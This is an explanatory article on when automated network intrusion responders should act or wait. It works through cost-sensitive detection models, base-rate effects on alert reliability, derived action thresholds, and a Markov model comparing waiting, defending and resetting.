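# When an automated cyber defender should hold back: cost models for intrusion response and their limits

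## What an automated intrusion responder does and how it can cause harm

An intrusion response system is software that chooses and carries out countermeasures after a suspected attack on a computer network. It can block a connection, isolate a machine or shut down a service, often before any person has looked at the evidence. These countermeasures cause harm when they disrupt legitimate work. Since about 2000, researchers have built models that weigh that harm against the damage an attack would do, which is hardest when the evidence fits both an attack and normal activity.

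*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks and defences run on a Swedish test network. Its 37 virtual machines imitate an organisation's office network, with a mail server, a file server and a payroll server. Simulated employees send e-mail and open documents. A simulated administrator occasionally connects to a machine remotely and runs commands on it, using Remote Desktop or PsExec, a utility for starting programs on another Windows computer. There is also an automated attacker, which targets the payroll server in one of its two configurations. The defending agent can power a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

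Suppose an alert shows that someone has just run a command remotely on the payroll server. Either an intruder with a stolen password or an administrator installing an update could have triggered it. The agent could shut down the server, but that would stop salary payments for no reason if the administrator ran the command. If it waits and the command came from an intruder, the intruder keeps control of the server.

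### From sensor to response

On every machine in the Swedish network but one, a monitoring program called Wazuh compares each entry in the system's logs with a list of rules, including 586 from a public collection. A match produces an alert, which goes to a central database. Every 30 seconds, another program collects the new alerts and translates those it recognises into attack steps, such as an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. It stores these steps with an inventory of machines, accounts and connections. Together they form the state estimate, the defender's working picture of the network. The agent takes this estimate as input and returns a single action, which may be to wait. Any other action becomes a command to a machine or to the firewall.

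An intrusion response system differs from older detection and prevention systems in that it chooses which action to take. *Towards automated incident handling* (Ossenbühl, Steinberger and Baier, 2015) describes a detection system as working on copies of network packets, so the original packet is already on its way when the alert is raised. A prevention system sits in the path of the traffic and can drop the packet, but it relies on a fixed pairing of attacks with responses. A response system compares several countermeasures and their side effects before choosing one. The paper's selection model treats every alert as 100% certain, as do several earlier models it reviews. That assumption is reasonable if someone else has already separated the true alerts from the false, but making that separation is the difficulty at the payroll server.

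Companies already run such systems. Microsoft has published the timeline of an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, where a user opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows program, mshta.exe, to fetch more code. Two detection engines raised alerts, and Microsoft's Defender software had isolated the computer 128 seconds later. It took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose a response, and 26 to carry it out. Microsoft chose the case to present a new feature, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how often it goes wrong.

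The pressure to act at this speed is growing. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes many intrusions at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators in which attackers used tools driven by language models. According to the bulletin, attackers' techniques haven't changed, but these tools make them faster and more widespread. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported that the agency was urging quicker containment and advance authorization. Both leave less time to phone the administrator and ask.

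### The responses, from mildest to harshest

| Response | What it does | What undoing it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the event and leaves the network alone | Nothing |
| Block a connection | Ends a session or bars an address at the firewall | Removing the rule, after which the user reconnects |
| Isolate | Cuts a machine off from most or all of the network | Releasing the machine; work that needed it has waited meanwhile |
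| Power off | Stops everything running on the machine | Restarting it; unsaved work and the contents of memory are lost, including traces of an intruder |
| Restore from a clean image | Overwrites the machine with an earlier copy | Impossible for anything written since that copy, unless someone saved it first |

Logging alone is sometimes the right response. Lee, Miller and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection* (2000), suggest recording an attack without responding to it when a response would cost more than the damage the attack could do. Their example is port scanning, in which an outsider checks which services a machine offers. Many businesses regard this as harmless. The lower rows of the table list disruptive actions, which take service away from legitimate users. Blocking a connection is also disruptive if the connection belongs to a customer.

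Makers of deployed systems rely on reversibility. Microsoft tells customers that their security teams can undo every automatic action Defender takes to disrupt an attack. When Defender automatically isolates a device from the network, the isolation also ends by itself after a set period, as iTnews reported in *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. The feature covers only workstations, so it would not isolate a payroll server.

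Reversing the command does not undo its consequences, though. An operator can release an isolated server in a moment, but if that happens after the bank's deadline, the staff still get their pay late. Restoring a machine can also be incomplete. A technical mishap once wiped the whole Swedish test network, and Nyberg and colleagues rebuilt it from snapshots that lacked some later additions, which they had to put back by hand.

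The same experiments also revealed harms that a list of responses would not suggest. The first version of the isolation command cut a machine off from the monitoring servers too, so the agent lost all information about the machine it had just isolated. The researchers had to drop an action that removed user accounts because the attacker mostly took over the root account, which has full control of the machine, and deleting that account broke the machine. Some commands never ran because a queue was full. Simulated employees who found their computers off switched them back on, until the researchers removed their ability to do so.

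False positives (alerts raised by harmless activity) have shut down many computers at once outside the laboratory. In 2017 the antivirus company Webroot distributed a faulty rule for 13 minutes. Its software then quarantined Windows system files and left computers unusable, as iTnews' *Webroot bricks Windows PCs after flagging system files as malware* reported. The suggested repair involved overriding the quarantine by hand.

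Other errors have been milder. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) describes a wave of false detections in ordinary Windows processes, which caused pop-up warnings and possibly stopped some webcams from working. In May 2026 Defender quarantined two trusted root certificates, files that Windows uses to check whether websites and programs are genuine, and according to PiunikaWeb (2026) a later update restored them. These products were quarantining files rather than choosing among countermeasures, but an intrusion responder can fail in the same way, when a bad rule raises a false alert and the alert triggers an action. One bad rule reaches every machine that subscribes to it, so an average false-positive rate is a poor guide to how much harm false positives can do on the worst day.

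### Alerts, beliefs and the true state

The true state of the payroll server is whether an intruder is on it. An alert records only that some activity matched a rule. The defender's belief is the probability it assigns to an attack being under way, given everything it has observed. The same alert should produce a different belief at three in the morning than during the administrator's scheduled maintenance.

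In the Swedish experiments, the true state, the alerts and the agent's estimate could all differ. The attack software logged what it had achieved, so the researchers could determine the true state afterward. The agent had only a database that recorded each suspected attack step as having happened, with no probability attached. Through an oversight, the machine where the attack started had no monitoring, so an intruder could remain there without triggering an alert. An estimate can therefore include attack steps that never happened or miss an intruder who is present. How much these errors worsen the agent's decisions is a separate problem from how it weighs costs.

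Setting the alert against the true state gives four outcomes. A hit is an alert during a real attack, and a miss is an attack without an alert. A false alarm is an alert with no attack behind it. Correct silence, the commonest of the four by far, is neither alert nor attack. Lee and colleagues attach a cost to each:

- **Miss:** the damage cost, meaning the full loss from an attack that runs its course.
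- **Hit:** the response cost, plus whatever part of the damage the attacker managed before the response took hold.
- **False alarm:** the response cost again, plus a disruption penalty for treating legitimate activity as an intrusion. Lee and colleagues point out that cutting off a legitimate user can cost as much as a denial-of-service attack, since the user loses the service either way.
- **Correct silence:** nothing.

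The costs of a hit and a false alarm apply only if the system responds. If it only logs the alert, a false alarm costs nothing and a hit costs as much as a miss. Whether an alert leads to harm or protection therefore depends on the policy, the rule that maps what an agent knows to what it does.

A policy assigns an action to each state of a system. The system in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) has three states (normal, under attack, failed) and three actions (wait, defend, reset), so there are 27 possible policies, few enough to compare by hand. The Swedish network has too many combinations of machines and alerts for that.

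A learned agent is software that learns its policy by training. It tries actions in a simulated network, receives a numerical reward after each step (here the negative of the attack and disruption costs), and adjusts its choices to increase the total. Nyberg and colleagues trained theirs on two million simulated steps before running it on the virtual machines. Its decision to power off a payroll server, for example, depends on the costs in the reward and on how closely the simulation resembles the network, rather than on a rule someone wrote.

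### Why most alerts can be false even when the detector is good

How strongly should an alert move the defender's belief? Less than most people would guess, as Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Take a detector that catches 99% of attacks and misfires on 1% of harmless events, and let one event in 1,000 be an attack. Among 100,000 events there are then 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 99. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless events, which is 999. Of 1,098 alerts, 99 are real:

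$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.99}{0.001 \times 0.99 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09$$

So the chance that an alert is real is 9%. A system that powered off a machine at every alert would make ten needless shutdowns for each justified one. Catching the last 1% of attacks would leave the chance at about 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 50%.

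Axelsson's own assumptions were harsher. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which stem from intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and misfired on one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alerts would be real. At one misfire in 1,000, only about 2% would be. He expected human operators to start ignoring the alarms long before that point, but an automated responder would keep acting on all of them, including the false ones.

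The false alarm rate also depends on what people are doing on the network. Nyberg and colleagues ran their system with no attacker present and counted the attack steps it still reported. In any 30-second interval, the probability of a given step being falsely reported averaged 1.7% when the simulated employees were absent and 3.3% when they were at work.

If a second detector, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, also flags the event, the probability that it is an attack rises from 9% to 91%. Additional alerts help much less when they share a cause. For example, an administrator who runs a remote command may trigger three rules at once for the same innocent reason, and the second and third alerts then add almost no evidence of an attack.

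Defender correlates evidence from different sources to reach the 99% confidence that Microsoft requires before it contains a machine. Microsoft's figure is precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. The 99% in Axelsson's calculation is a different quantity, and the detector above has a precision of 9%. High precision is desirable before a disruptive action, but a system can achieve it by acting only on the most blatant attacks and missing many others.

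*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008), an article in an operations research journal, notes that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The defender therefore needs a rule for choosing which signals to act on. Can a learned agent use a cost model to decide when to power off the payroll server and when to wait, and does the resulting rule still hold when the agent's estimate of the network is wrong?

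Researchers have taken four approaches to deciding when a defender should act. Lee and colleagues compare the damage an attack would do with the cost of responding. When alerts are uncertain, this approach leads to a rule that the defender should act once the estimated probability of an attack passes a threshold. Kreidl treats waiting as a decision with its own value, and finds that constant defending can have a higher long-run cost than an occasional security failure. Nyberg and colleagues combine attack damage and lost service into a single reward, and the defender learns to balance them through training. Others would hold back disruptive actions until further evidence or a person has confirmed the attack. *Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) examines when gathering evidence is worthwhile, using equipment faults in a simulated chemical plant, where a two-minute check can distinguish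 two causes that otherwise look identical.

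## The case for comparing attack damage with the cost of responding

Intrusion detection borrowed the idea of weighing damage against the cost of a response partly from credit card fraud detection. A card company that suspects a payment can have an employee check it, but if the payment is smaller than the cost of the check, the company approves it and accepts the possible loss. Lee and colleagues argued in 2000 that network defenders should reason the same way and leave some attacks unanswered.

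A defender that responds to every attack it detects uses computing resources and staff time on each response, and many responses also interrupt somebody's work. If an attack would have done little harm, responding to it causes a greater loss than the attack would have.

A response team's attention is limited too. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, the 2002 version of their work, Lee, Fan and colleagues warn that a team swamped with reports may raise its threshold for acting and so overlook a real attack. Ignoring minor events such as port scans leaves the team more time for serious ones, such as a stolen password on the payroll server. An attacker can also overload the detector by flooding it with malicious traffic before the real intrusion.

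Lee and colleagues judge a defender by the total damage from the attacks it misses. They consider the number of errors a poor measure because ten missed port scans count the same as ten missed takeovers of the payroll server.

### The rule, outcome by outcome

The damage cost is d, the response cost is r and the disruption penalty is k. The model also includes the residual damage ε, the fraction of d that still occurs after a response. It ranges from 0 (the response prevents all the damage) to 1 (it prevents none).

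| Outcome | Cost if the defender responds | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | No alert, so no response | d |
| Hit | r + εd | d |
| Hit, but the detector names the wrong attack | r + ε′d | d |
| False alarm | r + k | 0 |
| Correct silence | No alert, so no response | 0 |

In the third row, r belongs to the attack the detector named and d to the actual attack. The fraction ε′ is usually higher than ε because the countermeasure was meant for a different attack. For example, the defender might kill an intruder's processes if the intruder has gained access to a server, but have the firewall end the connections if the attack is a flood of traffic. If the detector mistakes a flood for an intruder, killing processes on the server won't stop the flood.

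The rule is to respond only if the damage cost of the attack the detector has identified exceeds the response cost. An attack with a damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 40 gets a response, which cuts the loss from 100 to 40 if it works completely. If the damage cost is 2 and the response cost is 20, the defender records the event and accepts the loss of 2. Lee and colleagues also count the cost of running the detector, mainly computing time, but they found no common unit for it and the other costs, so they compare it separately.

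### The experiment on the 1998 data

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on data from a 1998 evaluation of intrusion detectors organised by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had simulated a military network and injected many kinds of attack over seven weeks. The researchers turned the traffic into one record per connection, drew a 10% sample, and used 80% of the sample for training and the rest for testing. They added copies of the records of some rare attacks to the training data because a learning program would otherwise have failed to learn to detect them.

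They gave each category of attack two costs:

| Attack | Damage cost (d) | Response cost (r) | Does d exceed r? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining root access, meaning full control of a machine | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| Remote break-in, for example by guessing a password | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Denial of service | 20 | 20 | No |
| Probing, such as port scanning | 2 | 20 | No |

These scores are relative, and how to obtain such figures is a separate problem. Lee and colleagues chose the numbers partly to fit the desired decision. They assumed that a site could ignore probing, so they gave probing a higher response cost than damage cost. The experiment therefore measures what a defender saves by ignoring port scans, on the assumption that they deserve no response.

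The detector consisted of if-then rules learned by a program called RIPPER. One rule labels a connection "teardrop", an attack that crashes a machine with malformed data, if the connection uses UDP and contains at least two bad fragments. RIPPER is designed to minimize labeling errors, regardless of their cost, so the researchers combined it with MetaCost, a procedure Domingos published in 1999. MetaCost can make any classifier sensitive to costs without changing its inner workings. In Domingos's trials on benchmark databases, it almost always reduced costs substantially compared with a cost-blind classifier.

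MetaCost works by changing the training labels:

1. Draw many random resamples of the training data and train a classifier on each.
2. Let all the classifiers vote on every training record. The share of votes for a class is the estimated probability that the record belongs to it.
3. Calculate the expected cost of giving the record each possible label, and replace its label with the cheapest.
4. Train the final classifier on the relabelled data.

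In step 3, the expected cost of giving record x the label i is

$$R(i \mid x) = \sum_j P(j \mid x)\, C(i, j)$$

where P(j | x) is the vote share for class j and C(i, j) is the cost of applying label i to a record that really belongs to class j.

For this to work, the cost table C had to describe a defender that responds to everything it detects. Labelling a probe correctly then costs 20 and labelling it normal costs 2, so MetaCost relabels it as normal. If the researchers had built the rule into C, a detected probe and a missed one would both have cost 2, and relabelling would not have lowered the cost.

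The final detector had no rules for probing, and its mistakes and responses cost less in total than those of detectors trained without MetaCost. Over an hour and a half on a live network, its rules took 1.4 seconds of processing, compared with 73 to 77 seconds for the versions that still looked for probes. Recognising a scan requires comparing many connections over time, which takes more computation than any other kind of check. Lee and colleagues recommend logging the attacks a defender chooses to ignore, but a detector without rules for scans cannot log them.

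#### When the learned rules collapsed

All these results depend on two settings for residual damage. Lee and colleagues assumed that the right response prevents all damage (ε = 0) and that a response to the wrong attack prevents none (ε′ = 1). When they tried other values, MetaCost sometimes relabelled every attack as normal, which left the detector with no rules, and sometimes relabelled every attack as some form of denial of service.

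The researchers blamed the coarseness of their cost categories and expected finer ones to help. Arithmetic on their table shows how both results can arise. If the right response to a root attack still leaves 80% of the damage, responding costs 40 + 80 = 120, while ignoring the attack costs 100, so labelling it "normal" costs less. The same holds for the other three categories, so no rules remain. That is the correct result given those numbers, because each response costs more than the damage it prevents.

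If every response, right or wrong, prevents half the damage, a root attack costs 40 + 50 = 90 when labelled correctly but only 20 + 50 = 70 when labelled "denial of service", because the response to denial of service has a lower cost. The label then indicates the response with the lowest cost rather than the type of attack. Finer categories might separate some of these cases, but the learned rules would still depend heavily on ε, which nobody in the experiment had measured.

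#### A larger saving, and where it came from

The 2002 version replaced the four categories with eight. Root attacks launched from a remote machine now had a response cost of 60, for instance, and a simple probe had a damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5. Lee and colleagues ran six detectors, which organised their rules differently, and added up the costs on the test data:

| Policy | Total cost |
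|---|---|
| Never respond | 38,256 |
| Respond to every attack the detector reports | 27,105 to 28,255 |
| Respond only if damage exceeds response cost | 24,646 to 25,776 |
| The same rule with a perfect detector | 24,046 |

Most of the saving comes from responding at all. Responding selectively lowers the remaining cost by about 9%. The detector with the fewest errors did not have the lowest cost, which supports the claim that accuracy is the wrong thing to optimize.

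The 9% gain, though, comes entirely from not responding to events labelled as probes, the only attacks in the new cost table whose response cost exceeds their damage. A site with few probes would gain little. Lee and colleagues say that the results are specific to the mix of attacks in the test data and that no mix is typical of all networks. The detectors also mislabelled fewer than 0.2% of events, so the test provides little evidence about a defender whose alerts are mostly false.

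### The chance that the label is wrong

In the 2002 system, a decision module receives a report with the names of the attack and the target. It looks up d and r for that pair, compares them, and either starts a response or writes a log entry. The report doesn't include the probability that the alert is correct, so the module treats an almost certain alert the same as one that is probably wrong if the attack and target are the same.

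If the detector labels the remote command on the payroll server a root attack, the rule calls for a response because the damage, 100, exceeds the response cost, 40. But with the 99% detector from the base-rate example, only about nine in a hundred alerts are real. Ignoring a hundred such alerts would cost about 900, while responding to them all would cost 4,000, even before counting the disruption to the administrator.

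The 2002 detector records how often each of its rules is right and uses these figures to decide whether a connection needs checks that take more computation before it gets a final label, but it doesn't pass the figures to the decision module.

Probability influences the choice of response only through MetaCost. Suppose 30% of the votes on a training record are for a root attack and 70% are for normal. Calling the record normal has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30, and calling it a root attack costs 40, so MetaCost labels it normal. If the votes split evenly, the costs are 50 and 40, so MetaCost labels it a root attack. In effect, MetaCost applies a threshold to the share of root votes, somewhere between 30% and 50%.

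Lee and colleagues then stopped using MetaCost for this purpose. *Cost-Sensitive Modeling*, the relevant chapter in a November 2000 conference version of their work, gives a practical reason. With MetaCost, a site would have to retrain the detector whenever it revised its costs, whereas a decision module needs only a new table. The researchers treated the two methods as equivalent, which they are when the detector's classifications are certain. When the classifications are uncertain, the module responds to some alerts that MetaCost would have trained the detector to ignore.

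The earlier report calls for a response only when damage exceeds the response cost, while the conference version also calls for one when the two are equal. Denial of service is assigned 20 for both, so the system would respond to every such attack under the conference version's rule and to none under the earlier one.

### Deriving the action threshold

The repair is to weight each cost by how likely it is. Let p be the defender's belief that an attack is under way. If the defender waits, it loses d with probability p, so the expected cost is pd. If it responds, it pays r in any case, suffers the residual damage εd with probability p, and causes the disruption k with probability 1 − p. Responding is cheaper when

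$$r + p\varepsilon d + (1-p)k < pd$$

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives r + k < p[(1 − ε)d + k]. The defender should therefore respond when

$$p > p^* = \frac{r + k}{(1-\varepsilon)d + k}$$

The action threshold, p*, is the cost of responding to a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the damage a response would prevent in a real attack.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this threshold for any choice between two labels with known costs. Multiplying all the costs by the same positive number leaves the threshold unchanged, so relative scores are enough if they share one scale. Elkan also pointed out that it can be right to act as if something were true even when it is probably false. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost so much.

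The thresholds below use the costs from the 2000 experiment. The value of 60 for k is only an illustration, because the experiment's cost table lists no disruption penalty.

| Attack | k = 0, ε = 0 | k = 60, ε = 0 | k = 0, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root access | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| Remote break-in | 0.80 | 0.91 | Never respond |
| Denial of service | 1.00 | 1.00 | Never respond |
| Probing | Never respond | Never respond | Never respond |

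For root access with no disruption penalty and a fully effective response, the threshold p* is 40/100 = 0.40, so the defender should act on an alarm with a probability between 0.40 and 0.50 even though it is more likely false than true. A disruption penalty of 60 raises the threshold to (40 + 60)/(100 + 60) = 0.625. Without the penalty, but with a response that prevents only half the damage, p* is 40/50 = 0.80.

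A single alert from the 99% detector puts the belief at 9%, well below all three thresholds, while two independent alerts raise it to 91%, above all three. But when k = 60 and ε = 0.5 are combined, the threshold is also about 91%, so responding and waiting cost almost the same.

Comparing d with r also overlooks how much damage a response can still prevent. Lee and colleagues deliberately use the largest possible damage when deciding, as a worst case. In the 2002 table, a remote root attack has a damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 60, so the defender should respond under the rule. But if half the damage happens despite the response, responding costs 60 + 50 = 110, while ignoring the attack costs 100, even when the attack is certain.

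#### Why probing never gets an answer

For probing, the formula gives a threshold of 20/2 = 10, which no probability can reach. Raising k to 60 lowers it to 80/62, or about 1.29, which is still above 1. The threshold is 1 or more whenever r is at least (1 − ε)d, whatever the value of k. Better detection can't change this decision, because the cost of responding exceeds the damage it prevents even when the defender is certain of the scan.

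Responding to a probe is what Elkan calls dominated, because it costs more than waiting whether the probe is real (20 against 2) or not (20 + k against 0). Elkan considers such cost tables unreasonable for a classifier, since labelling something correctly should never cost more than labelling it wrongly. The table makes sense for a defender because the label triggers a response, which can cost more than the damage it prevents. A defender may therefore identify a scan correctly and still leave it alone.

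#### Which cost belongs where

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The cost table supplied with a well-known bank loan dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. But the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal, so the two entries should be equal.

The disruption penalty can lead to a similar mistake. Lee and colleagues apply it only to false alarms, which makes sense for a single connection, since it belongs either to an attacker or to a legitimate user. But powering off the payroll server stops salary payments whether or not an intruder is on it, so that loss belongs in r. Moving the 60 units of lost service from k to r raises the threshold for root access from 0.625 to 100/100 = 1, which means the defender should never power the server off.

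#### Getting a usable probability

Using a threshold also requires a reliable estimate of p, the probability that an event is an attack. Lee and colleagues copied the records of rare attacks, which made those attacks more common in the training data than in the original data, and MetaCost's vote shares reflect the altered mix. Elkan derives a correction that assumes only the frequency of attacks differs between the training data and the events being classified. If half of a classifier's training records are attacks and it gives an event a 90% chance of being an attack, the corrected probability on a network where one event in 1,000 is an attack is about 0.9%. The correction moves the estimate from far above the 0.40 threshold to far below it.

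Elkan advises training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterward to the classifier's probabilities. Sheng and Ling, in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, instead use the cost of mistakes on the training examples to choose the threshold. The two approaches can disagree. In a loan example from the Advanced Machine Learning lecture slides *Empirical Thresholding*, the formula gives a threshold of 0.75, but the lowest-cost threshold for one widely used type of model was substantially different. The slides list limited data and an unsuitable model as possible causes. For an intrusion responder, p* is therefore a starting point to check on held-out data, if the site has enough confirmed attacks to do so.

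### Choosing among several responses

Lee and colleagues give each type of attack one response cost, as though the defender had only one possible response. A real defender might end a session, isolate the machine or power it off, and these responses differ in effectiveness and cost. *A Pragmatic Approach to Intrusion Response Metrics* describes the next step, in which the system assesses the likely impact of the intrusion and of every available response during the incident.

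Stakhanova, Basu and Wong (2007) built a model of this kind that can respond before an attack is complete. It monitors the sequence of requests that programs make to the operating system. When the beginning of a sequence matches the beginning of a known abnormal pattern, and confidence in the match is high enough, the system compares the damage of leaving the intrusion alone with the cost of responding and picks the response with the greatest benefit. It also rates a response higher if that response has stopped attacks before. A false alarm could distort this rating, because isolating a machine ends the suspicious activity even if it came from an administrator rather than an intruder.

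The following year, Strasburg, Stakhanova and colleagues (2008), in *The Methodology for Evaluating Response Cost for Intrusion Response Systems*, proposed a formula for the cost of a response:

$$RC = OC + RSI - RG$$

Here OC is the operational cost of setting up and maintaining the response, and RSI is its impact on the system, meaning the harm it does to normal functions. RG is its goodness, which reflects how many of the possible intrusions it addresses and how many resources it protects. A response with serious side effects can still score well if it works against most of the attacks that might be under way, which is useful when the detector can't tell which one it is seeing. Stakhanova, Strasburg and colleagues (2012) later weighed the risk of damage, the effectiveness of the response and its cost in an add-on for Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, and tested the add-on on the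 DARPA data and real network traffic.

Goodness in this formula is a general score for a response. It doesn't state how much of a particular attack's damage the response would prevent, or how likely the attack is. The threshold model can include both if each response i has its own r, ε and k. The defender then picks the response with the lowest expected cost:

$$r_i + p\,\varepsilon_i d + (1-p)\,k_i$$

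The same formula covers waiting, a response that costs nothing (r = 0), disrupts nothing (k = 0) and prevents nothing (ε = 1).

Suppose a root attack with d = 100 threatens the payroll server. Powering the server off costs 40, prevents all the damage and has a disruption penalty of 60. Ending the suspicious session costs 10, prevents 60% of the damage and has a disruption penalty of 10. These are invented figures, with k counted as Lee and colleagues count it. The expected costs are:

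| Belief (p) | Wait | End the session | Power off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 9 | 22.7 | 94.6 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 49.7 | 40.6 |

Waiting has the lowest cost until p reaches about 0.29, ending the session has the lowest cost from there to about 0.89, and powering off has the lowest cost above that. If powering off were the only response, its threshold would be 0.625. Adding a milder option raises the threshold for the harsher one, so a defender with only drastic countermeasures will use them at lower values of p than one that also has mild ones. A cost model that evaluates each response separately does not capture this effect.

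### What a one-shot comparison leaves out

All these calculations treat each alert as calling for one decision about one attack. Lee and colleagues did this knowingly. In their example, an intruder scans a network, breaks into an ordinary account and then gains root access. They count this as three attacks because detectors of the time reported each step separately.

Treating the steps separately understates the damage from scans. The damage cost of 2 covers only what the intruder learns from the scan. Suppose a fraction q of scans lead to a root compromise with a damage cost of 100, and blocking the scanner's address would prevent it. The expected damage from ignoring a scan is then 2 + 100q, which exceeds the response cost of 20 when q is above 18%. At most sites q may well be lower, since anyone can scan a network and few who do will get in. But q depends on the site and on what was scanned,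 and the original table does not include it.

The comparison also leaves out time. Suppose the first alert on the payroll server puts the belief in a root attack at 0.3, when a response could still prevent all the damage. With r = 40 and k = 0, the threshold is 0.40, so the defender waits. Ten minutes later, further alerts have raised the belief to 0.7, but half the damage would now occur despite a response, so the threshold has risen to 0.80 and the defender waits again. Each decision is correct given the belief and threshold at that moment, but the first one didn't take into account whether two more minutes of watching would have shown if a root attack was under way while a response was still worthwhile.

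## The case for treating waiting as a decision with its own value

A defender that waits keeps the network running and can still respond later, when it may have more information. Waiting also gives an intruder more time. One way to count both effects is to treat waiting as an action like any other and compare policies by their average cost over a long run of quiet periods, attacks and repairs.

Kreidl built a very small model for this comparison. Journal reviewers rejected it in 2010 as too simple to have much practical relevance, and Kreidl posted it online in 2025. The model is simple enough that a reader can check by hand when waiting has the lowest cost and why.

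### Three states and three actions

In the model, the system is normal, under attack or failed, and time passes in equal stages. When the system is normal, an attack begins with probability p_A per stage. An attack in progress causes a security failure with probability p_F per stage. The "defend" action, such as killing a process the intruder depends on, repels the attack with probability p_D per stage. A reset always clears an attack, but it repairs a failed system with probability p_R.

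Each stage under attack costs c_A, each stage of defending costs c_D, and each reset costs c_R. If a reset doesn't repair a failed system, that stage costs a further c_F.

Kreidl first assumes that the defender always knows the state. Only three of the 27 possible policies are then worth considering. All three wait while the system is normal and reset it after a failure, but they differ in what the defender does during an attack. Their average costs per stage are:

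$$\lambda_{\text{wait}} = \frac{p_A\,\big[\,p_F\,\big(c_R + (1-p_R)\,c_F\big) + p_R c_A\,\big]}{p_A p_F + p_R(p_A + p_F)} = \frac{G}{Q}$$

$$\lambda_{\text{defend}} = \frac{(1-p_D)\,G + p_A p_R c_D}{Q + p_D\,[\,p_R(1-p_F) - p_F p_A\,]}$$

$$\lambda_{\text{reset}} = \frac{p_A c_R}{1+p_A}$$

G and Q are the numerator and denominator of the first formula. Each formula is the expected cost of one cycle, from normal operation through an attack and back, divided by the expected length of that cycle.

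Suppose an attack begins in one normal stage out of ten (p_A = 0.1) and causes a failure with probability 0.2 per stage. An attack does no harm until it causes a failure (c_A = 0). Defending works half the time and costs 4 per stage. A reset always works (p_R = 1) and costs 10.

| Action during an attack | Cost of one cycle | Length of one cycle | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 16 stages | 0.625 |
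| Defend | 8.33 | 11.8 stages | 0.704 |
| Reset | 10 | 11 stages | 0.909 |

If the defender waits, the system spends on average ten stages in normal operation, five under attack and one being reset, at a cost of 10 every 16 stages. If the defender acts, an attack lasts only 1.67 stages on average, at a cost of 6.67. One attack in six still causes a failure, which adds an average of 1.67 per attack for resets.

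Defending is therefore the better choice in a one-shot comparison, with a cost per attack of 8.33 against 10. But it also returns the system to normal sooner, and the next attack can begin from that state, so the defender incurs the slightly lower cost much more often.

Defending has the lowest long-run cost when c_D is below about 3.44. Waiting would have a lower long-run cost than even a defence that always worked at the first attempt if that defence cost more than about 6.9, although a reset costs 10.

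### What the advantage of waiting depends on

The result assumes that after an attack is repelled, the next one comes as soon as it would after a reset. This might be true of many independent attackers scanning the internet, since repelling one doesn't delay the next, but it wouldn't be true of an intruder who needs weeks to find another way in. In the example, defending and waiting cost the same if a repelled attack is followed by 11.8 quiet stages on average instead of 10. If attacks came once every 16 stages whatever the defender did, defending would cost 0.52 per stage, less than waiting.

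The advantage of waiting also depends on the attack being harmless while it lasts. With c_A = 1, waiting goes from the lowest cost of the three to the highest, at 0.938 per stage compared with 0.909 for resetting and 0.775 for defending. Defending is better than waiting whenever c_A is above about 0.33, a thirtieth of the cost of a reset. Kreidl's formula adds c_A to the cost of defending only in stages when the defence fails to repel the attack. Adding it in every stage under attack raises the cost of defending to 0.845, which is still the lowest of the three.

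A less visible assumption is that a security failure costs exactly one reset, because c_F drops out of the formulas when resets always work. That could suit a public web page that an operator can restore from a clean copy. On a payroll server, an intruder may have copied everyone's bank details before the reset, which a reset can't undo. If every failure also caused a one-off loss of more than about 1.6, defending would be better than waiting in the example.

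Unreliable resets further weaken the case for waiting. If a reset repairs a failed system only half the time and each unsuccessful attempt costs an extra 10, waiting costs 1.76 per stage, defending 0.97 and resetting at the first sign of attack 0.91. Kreidl shows that an immediate reset beats waiting whenever p_R is below p_F/(p_F + p_A), whatever the costs. This limit is two thirds in the example and rises when attacks are rare but fast, because there is then a lot to lose from a failure and little to gain from postponing the reset.

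With fully reliable resets, the speed of the attack has no effect on the choice between waiting and an immediate reset. Waiting costs less if

$$\frac{c_A}{c_R} < \frac{p_A}{1+p_A}$$

and p_F doesn't appear. Both policies pay for one reset per attack, and waiting postpones it. A slower attack does harm for longer but also postpones the reset for longer, and the two effects cancel. More frequent attacks favour waiting, because a system that the defender resets early soon comes under attack again.

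Kreidl's example therefore shows that a defender should not always act on a confirmed attack. On the payroll server, even the early stages of an attack may do harm and some losses are permanent, so acting is usually the better choice under the same formulas.

### Deciding when the state is hidden

All of this assumes perfect detection. The usual model for a defender that sees only alerts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the states, actions, transition probabilities and costs of Kreidl's model, plus a set of possible observations and an observation function that gives the probability of each observation in each state.

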